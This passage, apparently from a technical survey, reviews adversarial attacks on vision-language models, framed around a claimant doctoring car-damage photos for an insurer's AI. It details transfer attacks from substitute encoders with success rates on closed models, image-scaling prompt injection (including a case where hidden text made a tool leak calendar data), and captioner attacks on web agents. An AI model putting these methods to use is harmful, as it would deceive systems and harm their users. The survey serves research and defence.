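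The probes have to include images. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods designed for text-only models can fail to distinguish two vision-language models that share a language model but have different encoders.

#### Clues from commercial chatbots

In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) studied commercial products whose encoders are not public. They recovered details of the image processing, but not the encoder's name, by asking each product to count the cells in a grid of coloured squares.

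Suppose the encoder cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If each grid cell is 28 pixels wide, every patch falls inside one cell and is a single colour, with no edges. The system then often miscounts a grid that a person could count at a glance. With cells 30 pixels wide, many patches contain an edge and the system does better. Accuracy therefore drops whenever the cell width is a multiple of the patch width.

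Accuracy dropped at multiples of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, and at multiples of 16 for GPT-4.1-mini. The method also gave a patch size of 16 for Qwen3-VL, an open model whose settings are published. GPT-4o showed no regular pattern at first, which suggested that it resizes every image to a fixed size. Hu and colleagues then placed the grids on larger black canvases. If a system shrinks a canvas of width C to width W, the drops should be P · C/W pixels apart, where P is the patch size. On a canvas 448 pixels wide, the drops were 14 pixels apart, so W must be 32 times P. Further tests suggested a width of 512, which implies a patch size of 16.

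The full procedure took about 48,000 queries. A smaller version with 200 images per cell size showed the pattern and cost between $10 and $50. Many public encoders use patches of 14 or 16 pixels, so the result only shortens the list of candidate encoders. Knowing the resizing routine helps an attacker even if they can't identify the encoder. Hu and colleagues used it to raise the success rate of a substitute-encoder attack on GPT-4o from 78.5% to 86.5%.

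An attacker can identify a search service's encoder even if the service never returns an embedding. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified the text encoder behind a document search from the set of documents it returned, without their order or scores. The attacker runs the same queries through each candidate encoder and rules out any that retrieves a different set. Their queries included meaningless strings of letters. But the attacker needs a copy of the document collection, so the method wouldn't work directly on the insurer's private photo archive.

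### From the endpoint to the product

Fooling the photo search doesn't necessarily fool the damage assistant, because the search uses one summary vector per image and the assistant uses patch tokens. Even with access to the weights, Mei and colleagues found that attacking only the class token worked less well on LLaVA's captions. An attacker with only the endpoint has a harder task, because many different sets of patch tokens can correspond to the same summary vector. Training a copy of the encoder on the summary vectors doesn't remove this difficulty, because that training doesn't make the copy's patch tokens match the original's.

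Titan's embeddings are meant for search and classification, and the results of Zhang and colleagues apply directly to products that use them for these purposes. None of their query attacks targeted a system in which a language model reads patch tokens.

The endpoint and the assistant may also use different encoders. The insurer could have built its search two years before its assistant, or bought it from another company. The attacker's queries then improve the image against the wrong encoder, and success against the assistant again depends on transfer. The endpoint and the assistant can't share an encoder if the assistant uses a model like Fuyu, which *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) describes as passing image patches to its language model through a single linear layer. A company that offers an embedding service alongside such a model must run a separate network for it.

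The provider can also count queries and block accounts, and Hu and colleagues list query controls among the possible defences against their method. Random search is fairly conspicuous because the attacker submits thousands of nearly identical photographs. Starting from images made on public encoders hardly changes this, since it reduced the average on Titan only from 20,919 queries to 18,019. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that would take time and effort. Copying is harder to spot because 1,500 different photographs of cars look much like a repair shop's normal traffic.

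## Attacks built on a substitute encoder

Suppose the insurer's encoder is private and no endpoint exposes its outputs. A claimant can still download other encoders, alter a photograph until it fools all of them, and submit it, hoping it fools the insurer's encoder in the same way. In this threat model, the attacker has no access to the target's encoder, projector, language model or instructions, and sends it no queries before the final attempt.

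Attacks built on a substitute encoder looked weak against commercial systems in 2023, because only 3% of the images that researchers made on public encoders fooled Amazon's Titan. By 2026, 61% to 77% of the photographs altered with one method steered closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic towards a chosen description, though those figures depend on a generous definition of success. Other researchers have found that attacks almost never transfer between models when the attacker tries to defeat a model's safety training.

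### Why a change that fools one encoder can fool another

The three-pixel encoder, E(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃), shows how transfer can fail and how an attacker can improve it. The attacker wants the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to pass for a target photograph, (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), whose embedding is (0.9, 0.8). Changing each pixel by 0.1, the most the budget allows, can produce the image (0.3, 0.6, 0.2), which has exactly the same embedding as the target.

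Now suppose the target system uses a different encoder, A(x) = (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃). It gives the original image the embedding (0.5, 0.8) and the target photograph (0.7, 0.8). The altered image gets the same embedding as the original, (0.5, 0.8), so the attack has no effect.

The attacker can't see A, but can add a second substitute, B(x) = (x₁ + x₃, x₂). The altered image fails on B too, because the first attack exploited the way E adds particular pixels together. Raising x₁ by 0.1 and leaving the other pixels alone moves the embedding halfway to the target on both E and B, and also on A, which the attacker never used. This change works on all three encoders because it makes the image itself more like the target photograph, which differs from the original only in having a larger x₁.

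Full-size attacks do the same thing by minimizing a weighted sum over J substitute encoders:

L = Σⱼ Wⱼ · dⱼ( Eⱼ(x′), Eⱼ(x\*) )

where x′ is the altered image and x\* the target photograph. Real encoders also have more in common than these formulas do. Many of them learned from captioned pictures on the web, and a network that matches such pictures to their captions has to represent wheels, doors and faces somehow.

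Using more than one substitute encoder can make an attack much more successful. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, made attack images using three versions of CLIP, then repeated the attack with only one. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a vision-language model.) The targeted success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. All three substitutes belong to one family, so even modest variety among them rules out many image changes that work only on a single encoder.

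### From one summary to many local matches

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work with AttackVLM, which altered an image so that its encoding by a public encoder such as CLIP matched that of a target image. The altered images fooled open systems including LLaVA. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues reran the attack on six closed models using 100 image pairs, and it succeeded on at most one pair per model.

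M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, added random crops. At each step, it crops a random region of the image it is altering, enlarges it to the encoder's input size and matches its embedding to the target image's. A change that works only when the patches fall in one exact position will probably fail on the next crop, so the search favours changes that survive shifts and resizing. This suits an attacker who doesn't know how the attacked model prepares its images.

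According to Yuan and colleagues, matching whole crops captures little detail because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the summary of each crop mostly repeats the general content of the picture. FOA-Attack, published by Jia, Gao and colleagues in 2025, therefore matches local features as well. It sorts each image's patch tokens into a few clusters and decides which clusters to match using optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of items with the least total mismatch.

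Suppose that the claimant's photograph has two clusters, bumper and sky, and the target has crumpled metal and road. Each cluster carries half the weight, and the cosine distances are:

| | Crumpled metal | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Pairing the bumper with the metal and the sky with the road gives an average distance of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The opposite pairing gives 0.85, so the attack uses the first and alters the pixels to shrink its two distances. Half of the optimization then goes into making the sky look like road, which doesn't help the claimant.

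*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA-Attack to try to avoid that waste. The method scores each cluster by its best available match. Here the bumper scores 0.7 and the sky 0.3. Dividing by the average of 0.5 gives weights of 1.4 and 0.6, which the method multiplies by the penalty for leaving each cluster unmatched. Leaving the sky largely unmatched then adds less than half the penalty of doing the same to the bumper. The attack also optimizes over copies of the image at five brightness levels, from a quarter to four times the original, with random colour shifts, because closed systems may process colours in unknown ways.

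Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one small step guided by optimal transport works better on an unseen system than one that matches every cluster equally with every other. They assume that the clusters have a correct pairing and that the substitute assigns every wrong pair a cost higher by at least some gap Δ. They also assume that, on the unseen system, bringing correct pairs closer strengthens the resemblance to the target and bringing wrong pairs closer weakens it.

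The second assumption already says that the two systems agree about which features correspond, so the theorem works out what shared features would imply and doesn't show that they exist. The first assumption is demanding as well. With the paper's settings of 10 clusters and a smoothing term of 0.1, the theorem needs

0.1 · ln(10) / Δ < 0.9

so Δ must exceed about 0.26 for every cluster, even if the second assumption holds without error. The proof also covers only the version that must match every cluster, so the evidence for the new relaxed version has to come from experiments.

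### What the middle layers contribute

Most of these attacks match the encoder's final output. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which also matches layers inside the encoder. The attack selects middle layers whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the combined gradient of all the substitutes' final outputs. Within each selected layer, it matches only the 60% of patches that already most resemble the target. It starts with a coarse version of the target, 56 pixels wide, and moves to 112 and then 224 pixels.

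Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 image pairs, removing each part in turn. Without the layer selection, success fell from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4 and from 76% to 51% on Gemini 3.1, but only from 94% to 90% on the open system LLaVA-1.6. Removing either of the other parts lowered success by at most 8 points on any model. LLaVA-1.6 uses a CLIP encoder, like three of the attack's five substitutes, so matching final outputs was nearly enough for that system. This fits the idea that different encoders have more in common in their middle layers than in their final ones, where each has adapted to its own training task.

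Yuan and colleagues' method, FRA-Attack, weakens the fine-grained part of the gradient. They argue that this part mostly reflects quirks of the substitute, while the smooth part is more likely to work on other models. Before each step, they multiply every frequency component of the gradient by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the smoothest component to 1 for the finest. A component halfway up this scale keeps about 35% of its strength.

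On 100 pairs and six models, this filter raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 69.0%. The gain depended on the exponent. The success rate was 65.0% with an exponent of 1.0, 63.0% with 2.0 and 57.0% with 2.5, which was worse than no filter. The six models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence for the chosen exponent came from the intended targets' replies. A claimant can copy the published setting but cannot adjust it for the insurer's system. In the main test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack did slightly better without the filter (53.1% against 50.8%).

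### Results on closed models

Wang and colleagues used nearly the same test as Yuan and colleagues. Each team took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial images and paired each with a random target photograph from the COCO collection. Each attack ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, four times the claimant's. The closed model then described both the altered photograph and the target, and a judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as success. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and both teams gave their judge essentially the same instructions.

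The table shows the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured. M-Attack-v2 is a 2026 revision of M-Attack that averages over several crops at each step. MPCAttack, also from 2026, adds two substitute encoders from outside the CLIP family.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 52.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 71.2% | 27.6% | 32.1% | 50.7% | 59.1% |
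| M-Attack-v2 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 43.8% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| MPCAttack | 87.9% | 38.3% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 72.4% |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

MPCAttack and PRAF-Attack use the same five substitutes, so the 22.5-point difference on GPT-5.4 comes from how each attack uses them. PRAF-Attack needs little compute, taking 109 seconds per image on one A100.

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. Every attack did much worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. The cause could be a new encoder, a different resizing routine or a change in the language model, and outsiders can't tell which.

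Yuan and colleagues tested the older methods on GPT-5.4 and measured 23.4% for M-Attack, 27.3% for FOA-Attack and 37.9% for M-Attack-v2, all within about one percentage point of the table's figures. Their own FRA-Attack used only three substitute encoders and reached 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, so it was weaker than PRAF-Attack on one model and apparently stronger on the other.

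The two papers report very different results for one method, though. AdvDiffVLM, an attack that uses an image generator, succeeded 30.4% of the time on Claude 4.6 in Wang and colleagues' tests, but never in 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues let the attack follow its own procedure, which left visible artefacts, whereas Yuan and colleagues limited pixel changes to 16/255 for all attacks. A weak result for an older attack may therefore reflect how it was rerun more than how well it works.

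### How similar is similar enough?

The judge's instructions describe a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 as the same subject from a different perspective or with missing details. Ratings of 0.8 to 0.9 mean the same subject with highly related descriptions, and 1.0 means nearly identical. PRAF-Attack's success rates fall steeply as the required rating rises:

| Rating must exceed | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
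|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 40.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 17.7% | 25.5% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 9.5% |

The threshold can affect an attack's success rate more than the method does. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 55.4% at a threshold of 0.3 to 23.4% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.9. Comparing attacks from different papers therefore requires checking the threshold first.

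The attacks may work better than the low rates at 0.9 suggest, because even two accurate descriptions of the same photograph may not pass that threshold. Neither paper reports how often they would. If only half did, a rate of 9% would be 18% of what is attainable.

The weak attacks happen to serve as a control for the judge. The COA attack had no successes in 1,000 attempts on any of the six closed models that Wang and colleagues tested, even at a threshold of 0.5, so the judge rarely rates unrelated photographs as similar. The open model Gemma 3 is an exception. Four older attacks that failed almost everywhere else passed the 0.5 threshold on Gemma 9% to 16% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9, the 2023 AttackVLM succeeded 10.0% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than the new FRA-Attack, at 9.5%. Something about Gemma's descriptions apparently raises the judge's similarity scores independently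 of the attacks.

Yuan and colleagues also counted keywords, a measure that doesn't rely on the rating scale. GPT-4o extracted up to three nouns from each target description, and the researchers checked whether those nouns appeared in the tested model's description of the altered image. For Claude Opus 4.6, at least one noun appeared in 92% of cases, most of the nouns in 76% and all of them in 28%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 73%, 52% and 20%. The closed models therefore often described part of the target photograph's content, but less often all of it.

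For the insurance claimant, a rating above 0.5 would prove little. Photographs of a scratched bumper and a wreck both show a damaged car, so the judge might rate the pair above 0.5 without any attack. The claimant needs the system's output to include the word "severe", and a test built on random pairs of unrelated photographs doesn't measure that distinction. Yuan and colleagues tested only descriptions, so their results also don't show what happens when the system has to answer a specific question about the damage.

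### The budget makes a large difference

FRA-Attack's average success on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, measured on 100 pairs at a threshold of 0.5, was:

| ε | Success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

At 4/255, a claimant who files two claims a year would expect to succeed about once in 12 years. The attack could work more often than that, because photographs of a bumper and a wreck have far more in common than two random photographs. It could also work less often, because the researchers altered images already shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, while the claimant has to alter a full-size photograph.

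The larger budget makes the changes somewhat easier to notice. Wang and colleagues report an average image quality of 28.2 decibels for PRAF-Attack, which corresponds to a typical change of about 10 steps out of 255 per colour value. Changes of that size can show up as a faint texture on smooth surfaces such as car paint. PRAF-Attack also works less well when the original photograph has strong black-and-white patterns or when the target is full of dense text, so a forged invoice would be a harder target than a wrecked car.

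Untargeted attacks succeed more often than targeted ones, with fewer resources. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used three CLIP encoders and a nominal perturbation budget of 8/255, and concentrated its changes on the parts of the image that match a short caption. A judge counted as wrong 81.7% of the resulting descriptions from GPT-5.4, 80.0% from GPT-4o and 66.8% from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

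That concentration makes the budget hard to compare with those of other attacks. The method defines 8/255 as an average over all the pixels. Each pixel gets a base allowance of 1.6/255, and the rest goes to the parts that match the caption. If those parts cover a quarter of the image and the rest is spread evenly over them, each of their pixels may change by (1.6 + 4 × 6.4)/255 = 27.2/255. The rival attacks could change no pixel by more than 8/255, so some of the new method's advantage may come from larger changes where they matter most.

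### Does transfer depend on how similar the encoders are?

If shared features explain transfer, attack images made on CLIP should work better on systems that use CLIP than on systems with other encoders. Zhang and colleagues provide a test, using images made on a single CLIP encoder. Their attack succeeded 55.4% of the time on LLaVA, which uses a version of that encoder, compared with 41.2% on InternVL3 and 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, which have their own encoders. The success rate of VT-Attack, an older attack in the same comparison, dropped by almost the same amount, from 46.0% on LLaVA to 31.6% on InternVL3 and 31.4% on Qwen2.5-VL.

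Most of the other older attacks in the comparison also did best on LLaVA. TGR, for example, succeeded 35.6% of the time on LLaVA, 24.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 22.0% on InternVL3. Images that exploited only CLIP's quirks should have failed on the other two models, so the attacks' partial success there fits the idea of shared features.

Another test is to change the substitute encoders. Wang and colleagues added DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, and the encoder of InternVL3-1B to M-Attack's three CLIP models. The attack's success rate rose on all six open systems, by 7.5 to 11.4 points on five of them and by 23 points on InternVL3-78B. Shared features could explain the large increase on InternVL3-78B, which is related to InternVL3-1B. However, InternVL3.5-14B is also related to InternVL3-1B, and it had the smallest increase.

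Encoder family also doesn't predict some large differences in attack success. FRA-Attack's images, made using only CLIP, succeeded 80.6% of the time against Qwen3-VL-8B but only 28.0% against Gemma 3, although both models have encoders from the SigLIP line. Gemma enlarges every image to 896 pixels a side, four times the width of the test images, and this may weaken the attack's changes to the image. The two systems also differ in later training and language model, so comparing whole products can't isolate the encoder's effect.

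Zhang and colleagues instead attribute poor transfer to models relying on different parts of a picture. They compared the most important fifth of the patches for several encoders and for LLaVA, measuring overlap as the number of shared patches divided by the number in either set. For LLaVA and the large CLIP encoder, the overlap was 0.112. Two random selections would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%, giving an overlap of 0.111. LLaVA uses a version of that encoder and was the easiest of the three systems to fool, yet their important patches match no better than chance. Overlap in important patches therefore doesn't explain why attacks transfer.

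### The evidence against transfer

The strongest contrary evidence comes from attacks on safety training. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had full access to more than 40 open models and made images that defeated the safety training of the models used to make them. The same images had little or no effect on other models. They transferred partially only between nearly identical models, such as versions from two stages of the same training run.

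Images made to attack one system also failed on another system with the same encoder but a different language model. This result seriously weakens any general claim that access to a public encoder is enough to attack every system built on it.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that whether an attack transfers between models depends on what it targets. In their account, attacks on the input can transfer in general because every model receives it in the same form, while attacks on a model's internal representation, which each model arranges in its own way, can transfer only where the representations align.

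For example, suppose a copy of the three-pixel system has an encoder that outputs its two numbers in the opposite order, (x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₂), and a language model that expects them in that order. The two systems give the same answer to every image, so any change to the pixels that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker adds (0.2, 0) directly to the embedding, this raises the number for x₁ + x₂ in the original and the number for x₂ + x₃ in the copy. The attack has different effects on two systems that behave identically because it depends on the order of the numbers in the embedding, which the attacker's own model doesn't share with the other system.

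Their experiments, which include a test on 16 models, support the distinction. Attacks on an image classifier's internal representations worked on that classifier but not on others. Such attacks could transfer between vision-language models when the models' representations after the projector had sufficiently similar geometry.

An image attack on a whole vision-language model fits awkwardly into this scheme because it changes pixels, yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that it failed to transfer. One possible explanation is that the pixels serve only to give the language model a particular set of numbers after the projector, and those numbers have the desired effect only in that model. Another model, even one with the same encoder, has a different projector and processes the result differently.

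### Changing what a system sees and controlling what it writes

The transfer attacks in the tables also match internal representations, so the argument might seem to predict that they should fail too. They differ in how they specify the target. The attacker doesn't choose a list of numbers but a photograph, and each encoder converts that photograph into its own numbers. If a second encoder E′ is a rotated version of the first, E′(x) = R · E(x), then

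‖E′(x′) − E′(x\*)‖ = ‖R · (E(x′) − E(x\*))‖ = ‖E(x′) − E(x\*)‖

If two encoders differ only by a rotation, an altered image that is close to the wreck on one is exactly as close on the other. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so the distances change and the attack transfers only partially. Transfer still requires both encoders to treat the same photographs as similar, but they don't have to use the same coordinates.

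To make a model write something it has learned to refuse, an attacker has to overcome that particular language model's training, and the outcome depends on how the model turns its inputs into words. By contrast, an image that merely looks like something else leaves the language model working normally on false evidence. This would also explain why extra reasoning barely changed FRA-Attack's results. With reasoning switched on, success moved from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6.

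The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete, because the two groups of experiments differ in more than the attacker's goal. The attacks on safety training used images optimized through whole models, whereas the attacks on perception used encoders, random crops and several substitutes at once. *Jailbreak in pieces* defeated safety training with access to the vision encoder alone, so the goal can't be the only thing that matters. A cleaner test would use the same substitutes and optimization method for both goals, and submit the images to the same closed systems.

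Part of the insurance claimant's attack could transfer from a substitute encoder, because every good encoder probably represents the difference between a scratch and a wreck. But the wording of the damage report still depends on the insurer's own language model.

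## Other components through which an attack can enter

The argument about vision encoders has four premises: all the information the language model gets about an input passes through one component, the attacker can compute that component's output, some permitted input produces the output the attacker wants, and the rest of the system treats similar outputs alike. The same argument can apply to a resizing routine, a captioning model, a speech encoder or an image search, although each satisfies some of the premises better than others.

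### Images that change when they shrink

In the insurer's assistant, the resizing routine r processes every image before the encoder receives it. An attacker who knows the resizing method and the output size can compute the resized image exactly.

The simplest resizing method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block. If it shrinks the claimant's phone photograph twelvefold in each direction, it keeps one pixel in 144. A claimant who changes only those pixels, 0.7% of the photograph, controls everything the encoder receives, while a person looking at the full-size version sees mostly the original. Bilinear and bicubic resizing blend neighbouring pixels but give some of them more weight, so an attacker can concentrate changes on those.

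This kind of attack doesn't work within a small perturbation budget. Nearest-neighbour resizing leaves a change of 4/255 at 4/255, and averaging can't make it larger. To make new content appear, the attacker has to change a few pixels a lot, so the threat model should limit how many pixels change or how visible the result is.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the US security firm Trail of Bits, describes working attacks on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and several other products. In the most serious attack, a user gave an image to Google's Gemini command-line tool. The tool shrank the image, which revealed text that was invisible at full size. The model followed that text as an instruction and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The user had connected the tool to an automation service whose default settings approved every action without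 asking. Another product, Vertex AI Studio, displayed the full-size image, so the user never saw the version the model received. Trail of Bits demonstrated these attacks but did not report success rates.

#### Finding the resizing method from outside

An attack image prepared for one resizing method may fail under another, and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits identified each product's method by submitting checkerboards, concentric circles, slanted edges and similar patterns, which each method distorts in its own way. If a checkerboard with one-pixel squares is shrunk to half its width and height, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps every second pixel in each direction. Those pixels all have the same colour, so the result is solid black or solid white. Averaging each block of four pixels gives plain grey. An attacker can tell the two methods apart by asking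 the system what colour the image is.

To find the size to which GPT-4o resizes images, Hu and colleagues submitted test images unchanged and then resized to each candidate width. Resizing an image to the true width beforehand should barely affect what the model receives, so its answers should stay the same more often. Where 512 and 448 pixels gave different results, 512 did better on 320 images and 448 on 109.

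They also used this knowledge to make images that target one product but not another, by hiding the alteration in detail that one product's resizing routine preserves and the other's destroys. Images aimed at GPT-4o steered Claude 3.7 only 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for images made without knowledge of either routine. Images aimed at Claude were much less selective, working 18.5% of the time on Claude and 62.5% on GPT-4o.

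#### An attacker who doesn't know the method

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who does not know how the product resizes images. They trained an image generator to blend text into busy scenes, such as foliage or fabric, that is hard to read when the image is 512 pixels wide but readable at 64. They used an open model to select training examples, then tested 300 fixed images on four closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 58.75% of cases on average, the models missed the text at 512 pixels but read it at 64.

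However, the researchers shrank the images themselves, and few products would reduce an image that far. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336, the input size of LLaVA-1.5. Web agents shown the images rarely acted on the hidden text. Gemini 3 Flash did something that served the attacker in 12 of 300 cases (4.00%), compared with 7 of 300 (2.33%) for a baseline, and the difference could be chance.

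Querying the target seems to make attacks much more successful. *Chameleon* (2025) presents a resizing attack that adjusts its image after each reply from the target, and reports a success rate of 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt.

#### Hiding something from the model

Resizing can also remove details that a person can plainly see in the original image. If a routine averages pairs of pixels, the values 100 and 100 become 100, and so do 120 and 80. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that disappear in this way in the whole-number arithmetic of real resizing software. One such pattern, for bicubic resizing that halves the image, is (1, −3, 3, −1). Adding any whole-number multiple of it to four neighbouring pixels leaves the resized image exactly the same, as long as every value stays between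 0 and 255. Repeating the pattern over several rows makes a visible mark in the original image.

Cakiroglu and colleagues used such marks to make 45 pairs of images for three open models. The two images in each pair had different correct answers, for example because one had three marks and the other had two, but they were identical, bit for bit, after resizing. The researchers compared the models' scores on 18 of the pairs, and the two images in each got exactly the same score. The match here is exact, whereas the fourth premise usually depends on a near match being good enough. The method needs only the resize settings, not the model's weights or any queries.

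The method doesn't work at every size. It was possible in 17 of 20 configurations, and each of those 17 shrank the image by a whole-number factor. The researchers ruled out their construction for the other three. Some resizing methods have such patterns only in theory. With Lanczos resizing by half, at least one pixel would have to change by 63,150, far more than the 255 available. An attacker can choose a suitable image size, but ordinary photographs also limit the method. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to a size that allowed it, they got 48 working pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8 of them. A system that reads images at their original resolution is immune, as is one with a second path from the original image.

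#### Checking the small image

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product must shrink images, it should show the user what the model will receive. Zhao and colleagues propose a detector that compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears only in the small ones. The detector cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had adapted to the detector. Blurring and JPEG compression had almost no effect.

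The detector rejected none of 70 harmless images in the first test, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%. It also detects only text that appears when an image is shrunk, so it would miss the marks of Cakiroglu and colleagues, which disappear instead.

### Captioners inside web agents

A web agent browses sites and acts for its user. Some agents have run every picture on a page through a small public captioning model, then given the captions and a screenshot to a closed language model. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller who wants the agent to choose their item or report the wrong colour. The attacker may alter one picture that fills less than 5% of the page, changing each colour value by up to 16/256.

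The researchers wrote 200 tasks of this kind for a test environment with a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum. They used the captioner's weights to find an alteration that made it write text of the attacker's choice. They also tested agents without a public captioner, using pictures made on four CLIP encoders. With GPT-4o as the language model, the results were:

| Who writes the captions | Weights the attacker used | Captions that served the attacker | Attack success |
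|---|---|---|---|
| Public captioner | The captioner's | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Substitute encoders' | 38% | 19% |
| Nobody | Substitute encoders' | None to corrupt | 10% |

The first premise didn't hold in any of these agents, because GPT-4o also saw the screenshot. GPT-4o still carried out the attacker's goal in about a third of the cases where the public captioner produced the attacker's text. The third premise held unusually well because a caption is text, so the attacker can often get the exact words they want. An attack on an encoder can only get an embedding close to the target.

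The attack's success fell from 31% to 10% without the captioner, but the attack also changed. The captioner attack could insert whole instructions, while the CLIP attack mostly made a picture look like something else, such as a white phone instead of a black one. The table therefore compares the attacks available against each design and doesn't isolate the captioner's effect. The CLIP attack was also less effective because the picture was small. In a simplified test with other text describing the original picture, success rose from 13% for a 128-pixel picture in a 2,048-pixel screenshot to 38% for a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel one.

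Adding a component can make an attack less or more likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues gave the agent an evaluator, a model that reviews the agent's work and can ask it to try again. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received clean captions. It rose to 36% when the evaluator received the same corrupted captions as the agent, because the evaluator approved more of the wrong actions and sometimes rejected correct ones.

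In a different check, GPT-4o captioned each picture separately, and its caption replaced the public model's whenever the two disagreed. This reduced the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero, but it requires many more calls to GPT-4o, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. The attacker could also switch to the CLIP attack, which corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions. The captioner attack succeeded in 67% of tasks when the language model was GPT-4V, which is older than GPT-4o, so the rates for models released since this 2024 study may be very different.

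### Speech encoders and image search

Some audio language models answer spoken questions using a public speech encoder, such as the one in OpenAI's Whisper, in the same position as CLIP in LLaVA. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a targeted attack that uses the speech encoder's weights and never computes anything through the language model. The attacker synthesizes a recording a\* of a chosen command and computes its embeddings, which form a sequence over time. They then look for one faint noise δ that can be added to any recording a:

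maximize Σᵢ cos( E(a + δ)ᵢ, E(a\*)ᵢ )

The sum runs over the positions in the sequence, so the altered recording has to match the command throughout, not just on average. The search is harder than the claimant's in one respect, because the same noise has to work on many recordings, whereas the claimant alters a single photograph. The fourth premise is also uncertain, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. It treats (3, 4) and (6, 8) as a perfect match, but a language model might respond to them differently.

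*SoundBreak* (2026) covers attacks that alter only the sound given to models that take three kinds of input. One attack moves the audio embeddings that leave the projector away from their values for unaltered sound, so the attacker needs the projector's weights too. The first premise is weaker for these models because their other inputs may contradict the sound.

Attacking an image search takes less guesswork. Suppose the insurer's assistant fetches the three earlier claims whose photographs have the most similar embeddings and uses their repair costs as a guide. After the encoder produces the embedding, the search only ranks earlier photographs by similarity. If the bumper photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to earlier scratches and 0.45 to earlier wrecks, the attack on the search succeeds once the wrecks rank higher. A claimant with the encoder's weights can test the attack beforehand,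 using photographs from the web in place of the insurer's archive.

The fourth premise therefore holds by design for the search. The first premise fails for the assistant as a whole, because the language model still receives the new photograph. But if the search and the assistant share an encoder, the same alteration could affect both. The wrong repair costs would then seem to confirm the wrong description.

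The attacker can also plant an item for the system to find. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Gu and others, who had full access to a system that retrieves images. The system retrieved their altered images, which then influenced the replies of vision-language models in a simulated group of agents.

### Changing a component instead of reading it

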